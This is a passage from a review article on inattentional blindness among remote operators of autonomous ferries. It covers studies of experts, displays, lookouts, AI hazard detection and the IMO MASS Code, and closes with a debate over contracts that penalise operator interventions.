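The navigators were probably also not experts at this task, since they were used to handling a ship from its bridge rather than supervising ferries on a screen. Ekelund and colleagues argue that experience frees attention only once the main task has become partly automatic. Experts may do a job better than novices and still have to concentrate just as hard. The radiologists who searched lung scans, for instance, found only 55 percent of the nodules on average, so the search was evidently still difficult for them.

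### Basketball players, police officers and nurses

The best-known evidence that experience protects against inattentional blindness comes from Memmert (2006), *The effects of eye movements, age, and expertise on inattentional blindness*. Memmert showed the 1999 gorilla film to 24 people who had played basketball for about 12 years and to 24 novices. Everyone counted the white team's passes. Nine of the players missed the gorilla, compared with 16 of the novices. Memmert reports the difference as significant, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.08, so the evidence is weaker than is often assumed.

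Ekelund and colleagues combined Memmert's result with 13 other samples, for a total of 1,153 people. The table shows seven of the 14 samples.

| Experts and comparison group | Unexpected event | Experts who missed it | Others who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball players and novices | Gorilla in the film | 9 of 24 (38%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Police officers and trainees | Pistol on a car's dashboard | 25 of 75 (33%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
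| Paramedics with special driver training and ordinary drivers | Pedestrian | 29 of 65 (45%) | 55 of 95 (58%) |
| Paramedics with special driver training and ordinary drivers | Rubbish bin | 32 of 32 (100%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Advanced life support providers and people with basic or no training | Oxygen supply coming loose | 30 of 43 (70%) | 45 of 56 (80%) |
| Anaesthesiologists and medical students | Patient's head moving, or a leaking catheter | 21 of 31 (68%) | 18 of 46 (39%) |
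| Nurses with at least two years on a ward and newer nurses | Clinical warning signs | 11 of 21 (52%) | 3 of 19 (16%) |

The police experiment is the most persuasive evidence that experience can help. Trainees and officers with an average of 12 years on patrol each carried out a staged traffic stop and decided whether to issue a citation or a warning. The experienced officers were more likely to notice a gun in plain view, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). However, a third of them still missed it, and people who stay in the police for 12 years may differ from new recruits in other ways.

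The results for anaesthesiologists and nurses suggest the opposite, but they may not reflect inattentional blindness alone. The anaesthesiologists had to score any abnormalities they saw in a video of an operation, and the nurses had to collect clues to a simulated patient's condition, so finding the "unexpected" event was arguably part of both tasks. An experienced nurse who settled on a diagnosis early and stopped looking for clues would have made a different kind of mistake from someone who overlooked a gorilla while concentrating on an unrelated task.

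Ekelund and colleagues summarise the studies with an odds ratio:

*odds ratio = (experts who noticed / experts who missed) ÷ (novices who noticed / novices who missed)*

A value of 1 means no difference, and values above 1 favour the experts. The value is (50/25) ÷ (42/58), or about 2.8, for the police and about 0.3 for the anaesthesiologists. The weighted average for all 14 samples is 1.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28. Overall, 56 percent of experts and 62 percent of novices missed the unexpected event. Correcting for unfavourable results that may have gone unpublished lowers the average to 1.26 by one method and 1.06 by another.

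An odds ratio of 1.33 would reduce a miss rate of 50 percent to about 43 percent. In a group of 16 people, the size of each group in the ferry study if participants were evenly divided, that is a difference of about one person. Ekelund and colleagues calculate that it would take more than 1,000 participants to detect such an effect reliably.

The effect of expertise also varies a lot between studies. According to the prediction interval, which estimates where the true odds ratio of a new study would fall, expertise could reduce the odds of noticing to about a quarter or raise them nearly sevenfold. Experience may therefore help in some jobs and harm in others, but these studies are too few and too small to show which.

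None of the 14 samples involved gamers or seafarers. Ekelund and colleagues also left out three studies in which participants watched simple shapes on a computer screen, because that task had too little to do with the experts' skills. These studies are still relevant to gamers, who would have to transfer attention skills from a game to a ferry. One compared handball players with novice athletes, and another compared police trained in pursuit driving with novice drivers. Robson and Tangen list both as finding no significant difference in noticing.

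### A gorilla in a fingerprint

Robson and Tangen tested whether expertise can make people miss more. They recruited 40 fingerprint analysts from Australian forensic agencies, 10 of them trainees with at least a year's training, and 40 novices from a university community. Each participant compared six pairs of prints, thinking aloud while deciding whether the prints in each pair came from the same source. One print in the last pair contained an image of a gorilla. For half the participants, the gorilla was one centimetre tall and near the edge of the print, in a smudged or unremarkable area. For the other half, it covered most of the print and was blended in so that its outline looked like thickened ridges.

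| Gorilla | Analysts who missed it | Novices who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, near the edge | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Large, across the print | 18 of 20 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The difference for the small gorilla could easily be due to chance, but the difference for the large one probably is not (p ≈ 0.02). The analysts missed the large gorilla more often even though they spent about twice as long as the novices on the last pair. They were also better at the task, judging 93 percent of the pairs correctly compared with the novices' 69 percent.

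Robson and Tangen's explanation is that analysts learn to ignore differences in ridge thickness, which varies with how hard a finger presses. The gorilla was made of the same kind of variation. On this view, missing it was a sign of skill, and the same filtering may have helped the analysts match the prints.

The analysts may also have been more reluctant to mention something so odd. The groups do not differ significantly if only those who mentioned the gorilla while comparing the prints count as having noticed it. But Robson and Tangen also asked follow-up questions, ending with whether participants had noticed a gorilla, and everyone who then said yes could describe it accurately. The analysts were about twice as old as the novices (43 and 22 on average) and may have taken the task more seriously. Robson and Tangen reply that age or motivation should have affected both gorillas in the same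 direction. This is reasonable, though with 20 people per group it depends on a few individuals.

Robson and Tangen designed the large gorilla to look like something analysts disregard, so the experiment shows only that expertise can sometimes increase inattentional blindness. An operator might similarly miss a real hazard that looked like something they had learned from experience to ignore, such as a reflection on a camera lens or a flickering contact on a radar screen.

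### Are some people simply better at noticing?

Simons, Hults and Ding (2024), in *Individual differences in inattentional blindness*, combined results from 74 samples and found little evidence that any of 14 cognitive or 19 personality measures predicts who will notice an unexpected object. This gives little support to the idea that noticing the unexpected is a general ability, which employers could test for and gaming might improve. For most measures, however, the samples were few and small.

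The argument that gaming protects against inattentional blindness depends partly on attention breadth, the size of the area a person can attend to at once. Kreitz and colleagues (2015), in *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities*, found that neither attention breadth nor working memory reliably predicted noticing. So even if action games widen attention, players may not notice more unexpected objects. They also found that people who noticed an unexpected object in one task were hardly more likely to notice one in another. They conclude that inattentional blindness depends more on the situation, or even on chance, than on the person.

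Noticing may still be a stable ability that these tests measure badly. Each person gives only one clean answer, so a test of noticing is like an intelligence test with a single question. *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities or personality traits?* (Frischkorn, 2024) describes a plan by Simons and colleagues to test 2,000 people on three tasks each. One reviewer of the plan, Ruben Arslan, simulated a trait that correlated at 0.26 with people's underlying tendency to notice. With only one yes-or-no result per task, the measured correlation was 0.07 or 0.08. A weak correlation in a real study could therefore hide a moderate relationship.

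Abilities can matter more when people know what they have to do. In a US Army experiment reported in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), participants managed a simulated convoy of robots while looking for targets. People with poor spatial ability had worse situation awareness than people with good spatial ability, but nearly caught up when a software agent helped with route planning. By the same logic, gamers might be good at keeping track of several ferries without being any more likely to notice something unexpected on one of them.

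### Where cadets, officers and pilots look

Experience at sea seems to change where people look. Atik (2019), in *Eye Tracking for Assessment of Situational Awareness in Bridge Resource Management Training*, recorded the gaze of 45 people in a bridge simulator in Izmir, Turkey. Fifteen were first-year cadets who had never been to sea, 15 were more advanced cadets who had sailed twice, and 15 were experienced officers. Each spent 13 minutes in charge of a ship in heavy traffic with the radar switched off. Cadets and officers differed significantly in how long their fixations lasted, and heat maps, which colour a scene by how long people look at each part, showed that they focused on different places. The statistics cover only 35 people, because ten recordings were unsuitable for the software, and at most the first five minutes, because the ships later overlapped in the participants' view.

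In a bachelor's thesis, *Expert versus Novice mariners*, Printz and Svartengren (2023) compared Swedish maritime pilots with fourth-year students as they brought a simulated ship into port. The pilots divided their gaze between the instruments and the view outside. The students looked mostly straight ahead and at the conning display, which shows information such as speed, rudder angle and rate of turn. The pilots also steered more consistent courses. The study had few participants, and the software sometimes placed their gaze on the ship's deck when the recordings showed them looking beyond it. Printz and Svartengren cite a similar finding from aviation, where expert pilots scanned the cockpit faster than novices, with more and shorter fixations, and made better simulated landings.

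Better scanning does not prove that someone is better at noticing the unexpected, though. Atik's scenario tested whether people kept track of other ships, which a lookout expects to see. Printz and Svartengren's task was to steer one ship into one port. Good results on such tasks show only that a scan suits the task. A pilot could divide their gaze perfectly between the instruments and the channel without ever checking the passenger deck.

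A wider scan can help only if people miss the unexpected object because they do not look at it. On the ferry, that could explain at most four of the 16 misses. Quick scanning could make people more likely to miss what they do look at, if each fixation is too short for them to recognise something strange. Seafarers also learn to scan from a bridge, and their habits may not suit a remote operation centre, where an operator has to choose which camera to view.

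### Does experience help only with familiar dangers?

Experience may protect people only against surprises within their own field, which would reconcile these results. Navigators would then be no better than gamers at noticing a gorilla, but more likely to notice a boat breaking the collision rules. The police officers' advantage with the gun fits this idea.

The combined evidence does not support the idea that expertise helps more when the unexpected event is relevant to the expert's field. Ekelund and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.13 for the nine samples with relevant events and 2.10 for the five with irrelevant ones, the opposite of what the idea predicts. The difference is not significant (p = 0.35), and they warn against reading much into it. Their categories are also broad, and in the experiments with nurses and anaesthesiologists, relevant events were hard to separate from the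 main task.

The paramedics provide a closer comparison, because they and the ordinary drivers did the same task, judging whether photographed road scenes were safe, while the unexpected object varied. The paramedics missed pedestrians somewhat less often than the ordinary drivers, although this could be chance (p ≈ 0.10), and missed the rubbish bin more often (p ≈ 0.01). If both differences are real, the paramedics were better at sorting the scene by importance, which made them more likely to notice a pedestrian but less likely to notice the bin.

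Experience at sea has not clearly helped operators notice even nautical problems. In the collision experiment, navigators did no better than gamers overall, although the task involved boats on a collision course. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) compared 30 qualified officers with 30 cadets in what appears to be Chan's second experiment with a slowly drifting gyrocompass. Only 18 of the 60 recognised the fault. Half of each group had first watched a five-minute video about situation awareness and overreliance on automation, and the other half had watched one about navigation equipment. Officers who had seen the equipment video did not do significantly better than cadets who had seen the situation awareness video. Rank may still have helped somewhat, since each of these groups had only 15 people and the cadets already had at least a year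 at sea.

Experience probably helps most with the things an expert habitually checks for, rather than with everything relevant to their job. Police officers have reason to look for weapons at every traffic stop, while a ship's officer on a quiet watch may rarely compare one gyrocompass with another. This explanation comes after the fact, and none of these studies tested it directly. If it is right, navigators may be more likely than other people to spot a vessel that fails to give way, but no more likely to spot a swimmer in an unusual place or a fault they have never met before.

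## What could help operators notice the unexpected?

If experience at sea does not reliably protect operators from missing the unexpected, they need other help, such as training, better displays, a second lookout or software that monitors the camera feeds. A remedy reduces inattentional blindness only if it makes people notice more unexpected events. It may have other benefits, such as faster reactions to things operators would have noticed anyway, or better situation awareness of the traffic and machinery they were already watching. Most of the ship experiments on remedies measured reactions or situation awareness, and none tested whether participants noticed something they had no reason to expect.

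### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is to tell operators that people miss things in plain view. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Expecting the unexpected does not improve one’s chances of seeing it* describes a test of whether this knowledge helps. Daniel Simons, who ran the 1999 gorilla experiment with Christopher Chabris, made a new film in which players again passed basketballs and a gorilla again thumped its chest. The curtain behind the players also changed colour, and one player left the game.

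About half of the viewers who had never heard of the original film missed the gorilla, while everyone who knew about it saw the gorilla. But only 17 percent of those who knew about the original noticed either of the other two events, compared with 29 percent of those who did not. That difference could be due to chance, so the study does not show that a warning makes people worse at noticing other things, and it gives no sign that a warning helps. Simons also showed the film to an audience of vision scientists, most of whom knew the original, and most of them still missed at least one of the other events.

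A curtain that changes colour is closer to a test of change blindness than of inattentional blindness, and a warning may help more when a new object appears. Ward and Scholl's participants had just missed one object and knew that others might follow, and most of them noticed the next one even when it was of a new kind. But they had been warned minutes earlier, whereas an operator would have to stay alert through weeks of uneventful crossings.

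In Simons's study, only the warning that named the object worked perfectly. This favours specific instructions, such as checking the passenger deck at every departure, over general advice to expect surprises. A checklist leads operators to expect the hazards it lists, but it does not help them notice others and may even narrow their attentional set to the listed ones.

Practice on the main task reduced misses in the experiments that Näsholm and colleagues cite, but participants in those experiments had something to do, such as counting passes. Operators whose main task is already undemanding may gain little from practising it. Alsos argues in the Ocean Autonomy Cluster article that operators need regular training in taking control because their skills deteriorate without it, though such training would help them once they have noticed a problem.

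### Pointing out what has changed

Software can track changes for the operator. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) reports a test of this idea in a simulation of dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a vessel in place using the vessel's propellers and thrusters. Drilling rigs and cable-laying ships use such systems. The operator has little to do until a sensor or thruster fails and the vessel starts to drift. Two experienced operators told the researchers that they look for such failures by watching for changes in the key readings.

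Twenty-two students each worked through 12 scenarios of about five minutes. They monitored nine readings, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the set position. Partway through a scenario, up to six readings could start to rise or fall, or a reading could freeze. Then a loud alarm sounded, and the student chose one of six responses, from "OK" to "Detach". In half of the scenarios, an arrow appeared and stayed on the screen beside any reading that had changed markedly within five seconds. In half of the scenarios, the students spent roughly the last two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task.

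| Before the alarm | Arrows | Correct decisions | Rated effort (0–150) | Self-rated situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring throughout | No | 80% | 50 | 64% |
| Monitoring throughout | Yes | 70% | 53 | 64% |
| Interrupted | No | 58% | 79 | 59% |
| Interrupted | Yes | 78% | 67 | 65% |

After an interruption, the arrows restored students' accuracy to about the level of those who had monitored without a break. Interrupted students also responded slightly faster with the arrows, in 23.9 seconds rather than 26.4, but the difference was significant only in the one-tailed test that van der Kleij and colleagues used. Uninterrupted students took about 15 seconds, and the arrows did not help them. Their accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent with the arrows, but that could be chance.

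This could be useful in a remote operation centre, where an operator may turn from one ship to another that has just raised an alarm and need to know what has happened. But the arrows helped with a handover after a loud noise had already drawn the students' attention, and the students knew which nine readings mattered. Arrows can mark only quantities that somebody has chosen to measure, so they would not have pointed to a swimmer, or to a gorilla among the passengers.

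### Showing the automation's reasoning

Operators can supervise a ship better if they know what the automation is trying to do. Designers call this transparency, and van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, applies it to automatic collision avoidance. Van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work, then designed displays with the help of five navigators. The displays showed the system's decisions, planned actions and reasoning in layers. In an experiment with 34 navigators, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, but not mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

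The extra information did not add to the navigators' workload, which is encouraging because a fuller screen could easily have done so. It helps mainly with judging the automation's plan, a task that the seven deck officers in the Storfjorden experiment often got wrong. Navigators can judge a plan better if they can see which vessels it takes into account.

Such a display could also help operators take over when the system has missed something. An operator who sees a yacht on the camera feed but no mark for it on the display knows that the system will not steer around it. This protects against overreliance, but the operator still has to notice the yacht, and seeing everything the system has detected might give them less reason to look for anything else.

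### Hiding what seems unimportant

If clutter uses up attention, a simpler screen should free some of it. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) reports a test of this idea for monitoring an engine room from shore. Sixteen marine engineers, who averaged about four years at sea, used two displays that grouped the same readings by what they revealed about the engine. The fuller display showed every reading at once, while the simpler one showed only the most important readings and let the engineer click on a group to see the others.

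Each engineer completed four trials of nine and a half minutes, with two faults per trial. Each fault lasted two minutes and showed in at least one reading that appeared on both displays. The engineers had to name any abnormal reading aloud. For the two easier faults, an air cooler leak and an exhaust valve leak, performance did not differ significantly between the displays. For the two harder ones, a worn cooling water pump and a blocked air filter, the engineers detected the faults faster and more often with the fuller display. With the simpler display, they more often failed to realise that anything had changed.

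Most of the engineers clicked continually to open the hidden readings, although the researchers had expected them to do so only occasionally, when something looked unclear. The clicking kept the engineers' attention near the mouse pointer. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling, which means staying with one piece of information for too long and missing others. All the engineers attended to the relevant indicators at least once while each fault was developing, but some still did not recognise the change. They resemble the 12 people who looked at the gorilla on the ferry without reporting it, except that the engineers knew faults might occur.

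The result suggests that constant clicking is more of a problem than a simple display. The shore crews that SINTEF describes will also have a reduced display, but their system will open the full view itself when it detects a problem, so they won't need to click constantly. The experiment compared the two new displays only with each other, so it cannot show whether either is better than the screens engineers use now.

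### A second pair of eyes

A human lookout can recognise things that nobody has programmed a computer to detect. Ronca, Uflaz and colleagues (2023), in *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System*, tested the value of a lookout on a simulated conventional bridge. They recreated a collision in the Dover Strait in October 2008, which happened shortly before five in the morning in good visibility. Neither ship had a lookout on the bridge, and the officer of one ship did not detect the other ship before they collided.

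Thirteen officers handled the situation alone, and 13 others had a lookout beside them. The officers with a lookout reacted 22.5 percent faster. Ronca and colleagues report that the lookout reduced the probability of a collision by 61.5 percent, which would correspond to eight fewer collisions in a group of 13. Recordings of brain activity indicated lower workload and stress and higher attention among the officers with a lookout, although the two groups' own ratings of their workload did not differ significantly.

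These are large effects for a small experiment, but they do not show that two people notice more than one. The same person served as the lookout in every session and was told to report all targets promptly and consistently. Within the first few sessions, this person knew where the other ship would come from. A real lookout would not know this and might also miss the ship, so the experiment measured how much an officer gains from timely reports.

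Older findings better support the idea that a lookout would notice more. In the 1970s, everyone who watched Neisser's ball game without a counting task saw the woman with the umbrella. A lookout with no other duties is in a similar position, which is also why the collision regulations and watchkeeping rules keep lookouts free of other work. If the second person also has alarms to clear and ships to steer, much of the advantage may disappear. As a rough guide, two operators who each miss an event half the time would both miss it 25 percent of the time if their misses were independent. If the same things absorb both of them, the figure could rise to as much as 50 percent.

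A dedicated lookout would face the opposite problem of having too little to do, and nobody has tested how well one would perform after several hours of watching camera feeds. The cost would also cancel much of the saving that makes shore supervision attractive.

### Software that watches the cameras

Computers could also watch the camera feeds, since they do not get bored. The usual method is object detection. Engineers train a program on many labelled pictures of things such as boats and buoys until it can find and name the same kinds of object in new pictures. A separate program then works out whether any of them is on a collision course. The warnings in the collision experiment helped people take control in time, but they concerned a boat, the most predictable hazard on a canal.

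Such a detector can recognize only the categories its designers gave it. If they left out the flag that signals a diver below, the detector may miss the flag or misclassify it. Even a correct outline of the flag would not be enough, because the danger is to the person in the water, whose presence the operator must infer from the flag. Object detection therefore tends to fail on the rare events that the operator is there to catch.

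Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, try to overcome this with a vision-language model, a program trained on vast numbers of images and texts from the internet. Such a model can describe a scene and reason about it without special training on ships. Their system works in several steps:

1. A fast program turns each camera picture into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares this with ordinary pictures from earlier trips. If the difference is large, it raises an alert.
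2. Other software marks which parts of the picture are water and draws a few short, numbered routes that stay on it.
3. The vision-language model examines the picture and chooses one of the routes, or tells the vessel to hold its position.
4. The vessel carries out the manoeuvre until the operator takes over with a joystick, which always has priority.

The researchers tested the model's choices on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the scene understanding of slower ones. That is fast enough to be useful because experiments on inland vessels, cited by Christensen and colleagues, suggest that operators can need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simple situations. The chosen manoeuvres matched people's judgements better than those produced by simple geometric rules, such as keeping course or moving towards the most open water. In scenes with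 a fire, they also took the vessel farther from it. A trial on the water showed that the full sequence worked, from the alert to the operator's takeover.

This improves on fixed categories, since the model can recognise a burning boat without being trained to look for one. But the system still depends on its designers' foresight. The model examines a scene only after the fast program has found it unusual, and a hazard can look ordinary. For example, a passenger climbing over a railing may change only a small part of a picture full of passengers. Christensen and colleagues also have little evidence that their fast program works at sea. Somebody has to think of the hazards in any set of test scenes, so success on 40 of them is weaker evidence that the system can detect hazards nobody thought of.

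A cheaper and faster model could examine every picture, which would make the fast program unnecessary. False alarms would then become the main difficulty. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 involves a real hazard, and the model flags 95 percent of those crossings and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Over 1,000 crossings, it would raise about one genuine alert and ten false ones, so about 9 percent of its alerts would be genuine. Operators who learned this might stop taking the alerts seriously.

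Christensen and colleagues did not measure whether operators noticed more with the system than without it. The greatest strength of their design may be that it does not depend on operators noticing more, because a vessel that stops at a safe distance from a fire gains time even if no one ashore has seen the fire yet. If the software does not detect the hazard, the operator still has to notice it unaided.

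### Graphics on top of the view

When software finds a hazard, it can draw a box around it on the camera picture. However, research on head-up displays suggests that added graphics can themselves cause people to miss things. These displays, which pilots and drivers have used for years, similarly project information onto the view ahead so that people need not look down.

de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDs*, describe an early NASA experiment in which two of eight pilots never detected an aircraft that taxied onto their runway. Pilots also took longer to respond to it when they used a head-up display than when they used ordinary instruments. The two displays had different formats, which made the result hard to interpret. Wickens and Long later showed pilots identical symbols in both positions, and those who saw them head-up were again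 slower to respond to an unexpected aircraft on the runway. The pilots' eyes were pointing in the right direction, but their attention was on the symbols.

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard studied the question outside the simulator. Their participants drove a real car on the road while reading text messages on a head-up display and trying to detect events ahead, such as the brake lights of the car in front. The researchers give the example of a driver who looks at a lit brake light but does not notice it. Text messages are deliberately distracting graphics, and drivers have less time than ferry operators, so the size of any effect would not carry over to a remote operation centre.

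The design of the graphics affects how likely people are to miss things. In the research that de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard review, symbols that line up with objects outside, such as an outline of the runway, seem to make misses less likely. Two recent studies also found that boxes around pedestrians or braking cars reduced drivers' inattentional blindness. This is the most direct evidence that any display helps people notice hazards, though it comes from driving. But a tunnel-shaped guidance symbol, which shows pilots where to fly and corresponds to nothing outside, appears to make misses more likely.

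Software that draws boxes around hazards on a ferry's camera feed would probably help operators notice those hazards, but it might also make them more likely to miss anything it didn't box. After months of seeing a box around every dangerous boat, an operator might start looking for boxes rather than boats. A swimmer without a box would then be outside their attentional set, the features they are looking for. An experiment could test this by leaving the box off a single hazard.

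### What the international code requires

In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The code is voluntary and covers cargo ships, so it does not apply to passenger ferries. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships*.

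Under the code, every ship should have a human master, who may work ashore if nobody is aboard. Remote operators should have at least the qualifications required by the international convention for seafarers, plus training in remote operation. They should be able to understand what the system is doing, check its decisions and override it with simple controls that work immediately and independently of the automation. They should also, in the code's words, "always be able and prepared" to take over from the automation, and should have ample time and information to establish situation awareness.

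The code's most detailed provisions relevant to attention are those on alerts. A situation should produce no more than one alert if practicable, and the system should keep the total number down. Sounds should guide operators to the right workstation. A station that handles several ships should sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass some of them to a colleague. For fires, there should be one means of detection and an independent means of confirmation, and a further alarm should sound automatically if nobody acknowledges the first.

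All of this should make handovers safer. The code offers much less help with takeovers, in which no alert sounds. Its chapter on watchkeeping says only that duties should be "designed to maintain operational attentiveness", without explaining how. This leaves companies free to try different solutions, as a goal-based code is meant to, but it gives authorities no standard for judging whether a watch is attentive enough. The chapter sets no maximum number of ships per operator, although the code suggests that authorities may need to review an approval when a centre takes on a second ship.

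The code could still lead to better evidence. Under it, remote operators should take part in validating a system in realistic scenarios before the system receives its certificates. A company could include an event that the operators did not expect and record how many noticed it. However, the chapter on testing neither requires nor recommends this, so a system could pass with operators who had responded well only to alarms.

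### Should taking control cost money?

Rules can also discourage people from acting on what they notice. This is at issue in the dispute over the Lavik–Oppedal ferries in Norway, whose operating company faces penalties if too few crossings take place without human intervention. The contract describes 23 functions to be automated on all four ferries, according to a Fjord1 press release (2024). The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, which awarded the contract, understandably sets targets, because without them the company could keep sailing by hand and never develop the automation it promised.

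Aalberg and Alsos object to linking interventions to money. In the Ocean Autonomy Cluster article, Aalberg says that an operator may want to step in because of a failure, a lack of trust in the system or just a feeling that something is wrong. Aalberg thinks that if this happens too often, it will have consequences for both the company and the crew. Aalberg adds that contracts already influence how crews sail, for example when they speed up slightly to stay on schedule.

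The 2034 target of 20 consecutive days without intervention could create more pressure than the percentages. Suppose that the ferries make a total of 100 departures a day, that operators have good reason to step in on one departure in 1,000, and that any intervention breaks the run. The chance of completing a given 20 days without intervention is then 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 percent. The company could start again many times, but an operator on the nineteenth day would know that a single precaution could erase 18 days of progress.

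A penalty affects how sure operators want to be before they act, not how well they can see a swimmer. In signal detection theory, this means that it shifts their bias towards answering "no" but leaves their sensitivity unchanged. The participants in Nartker and colleagues' last experiment, who had a *d′* of 2.0 and a *c* of 0.45, reported 71 percent of the shapes that crossed their screens. If the fear of a penalty raised *c* to 1, the same people would report only 50 percent, while their false alarm rate would fall from 7 to 2 percent. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because operators are not watching abstract shapes. No one has measured how the Norwegian contract affects crews.

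If such a shift occurs, it would do the most harm when an operator has only a vague impression of something odd, like the guards who noticed a figure in the alley but could not say what she was doing. A brief stop would give the operator time to look again, and it usually has few drawbacks on a short crossing. Aalberg argues that crews should be encouraged to intervene when they think it necessary. The contract could keep its targets and still encourage this by not counting reasonable precautions against the company, though somebody would have to decide which precautions were reasonable.

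Another unfairness, according to Alsos, is that the maritime sector tends to blame the captain even when technology or the organisation contributed to an accident. An operator may cost the company money by stopping the ferry for what turns out to be a floating log, but is likely to take the blame if they wait and hit a kayak.
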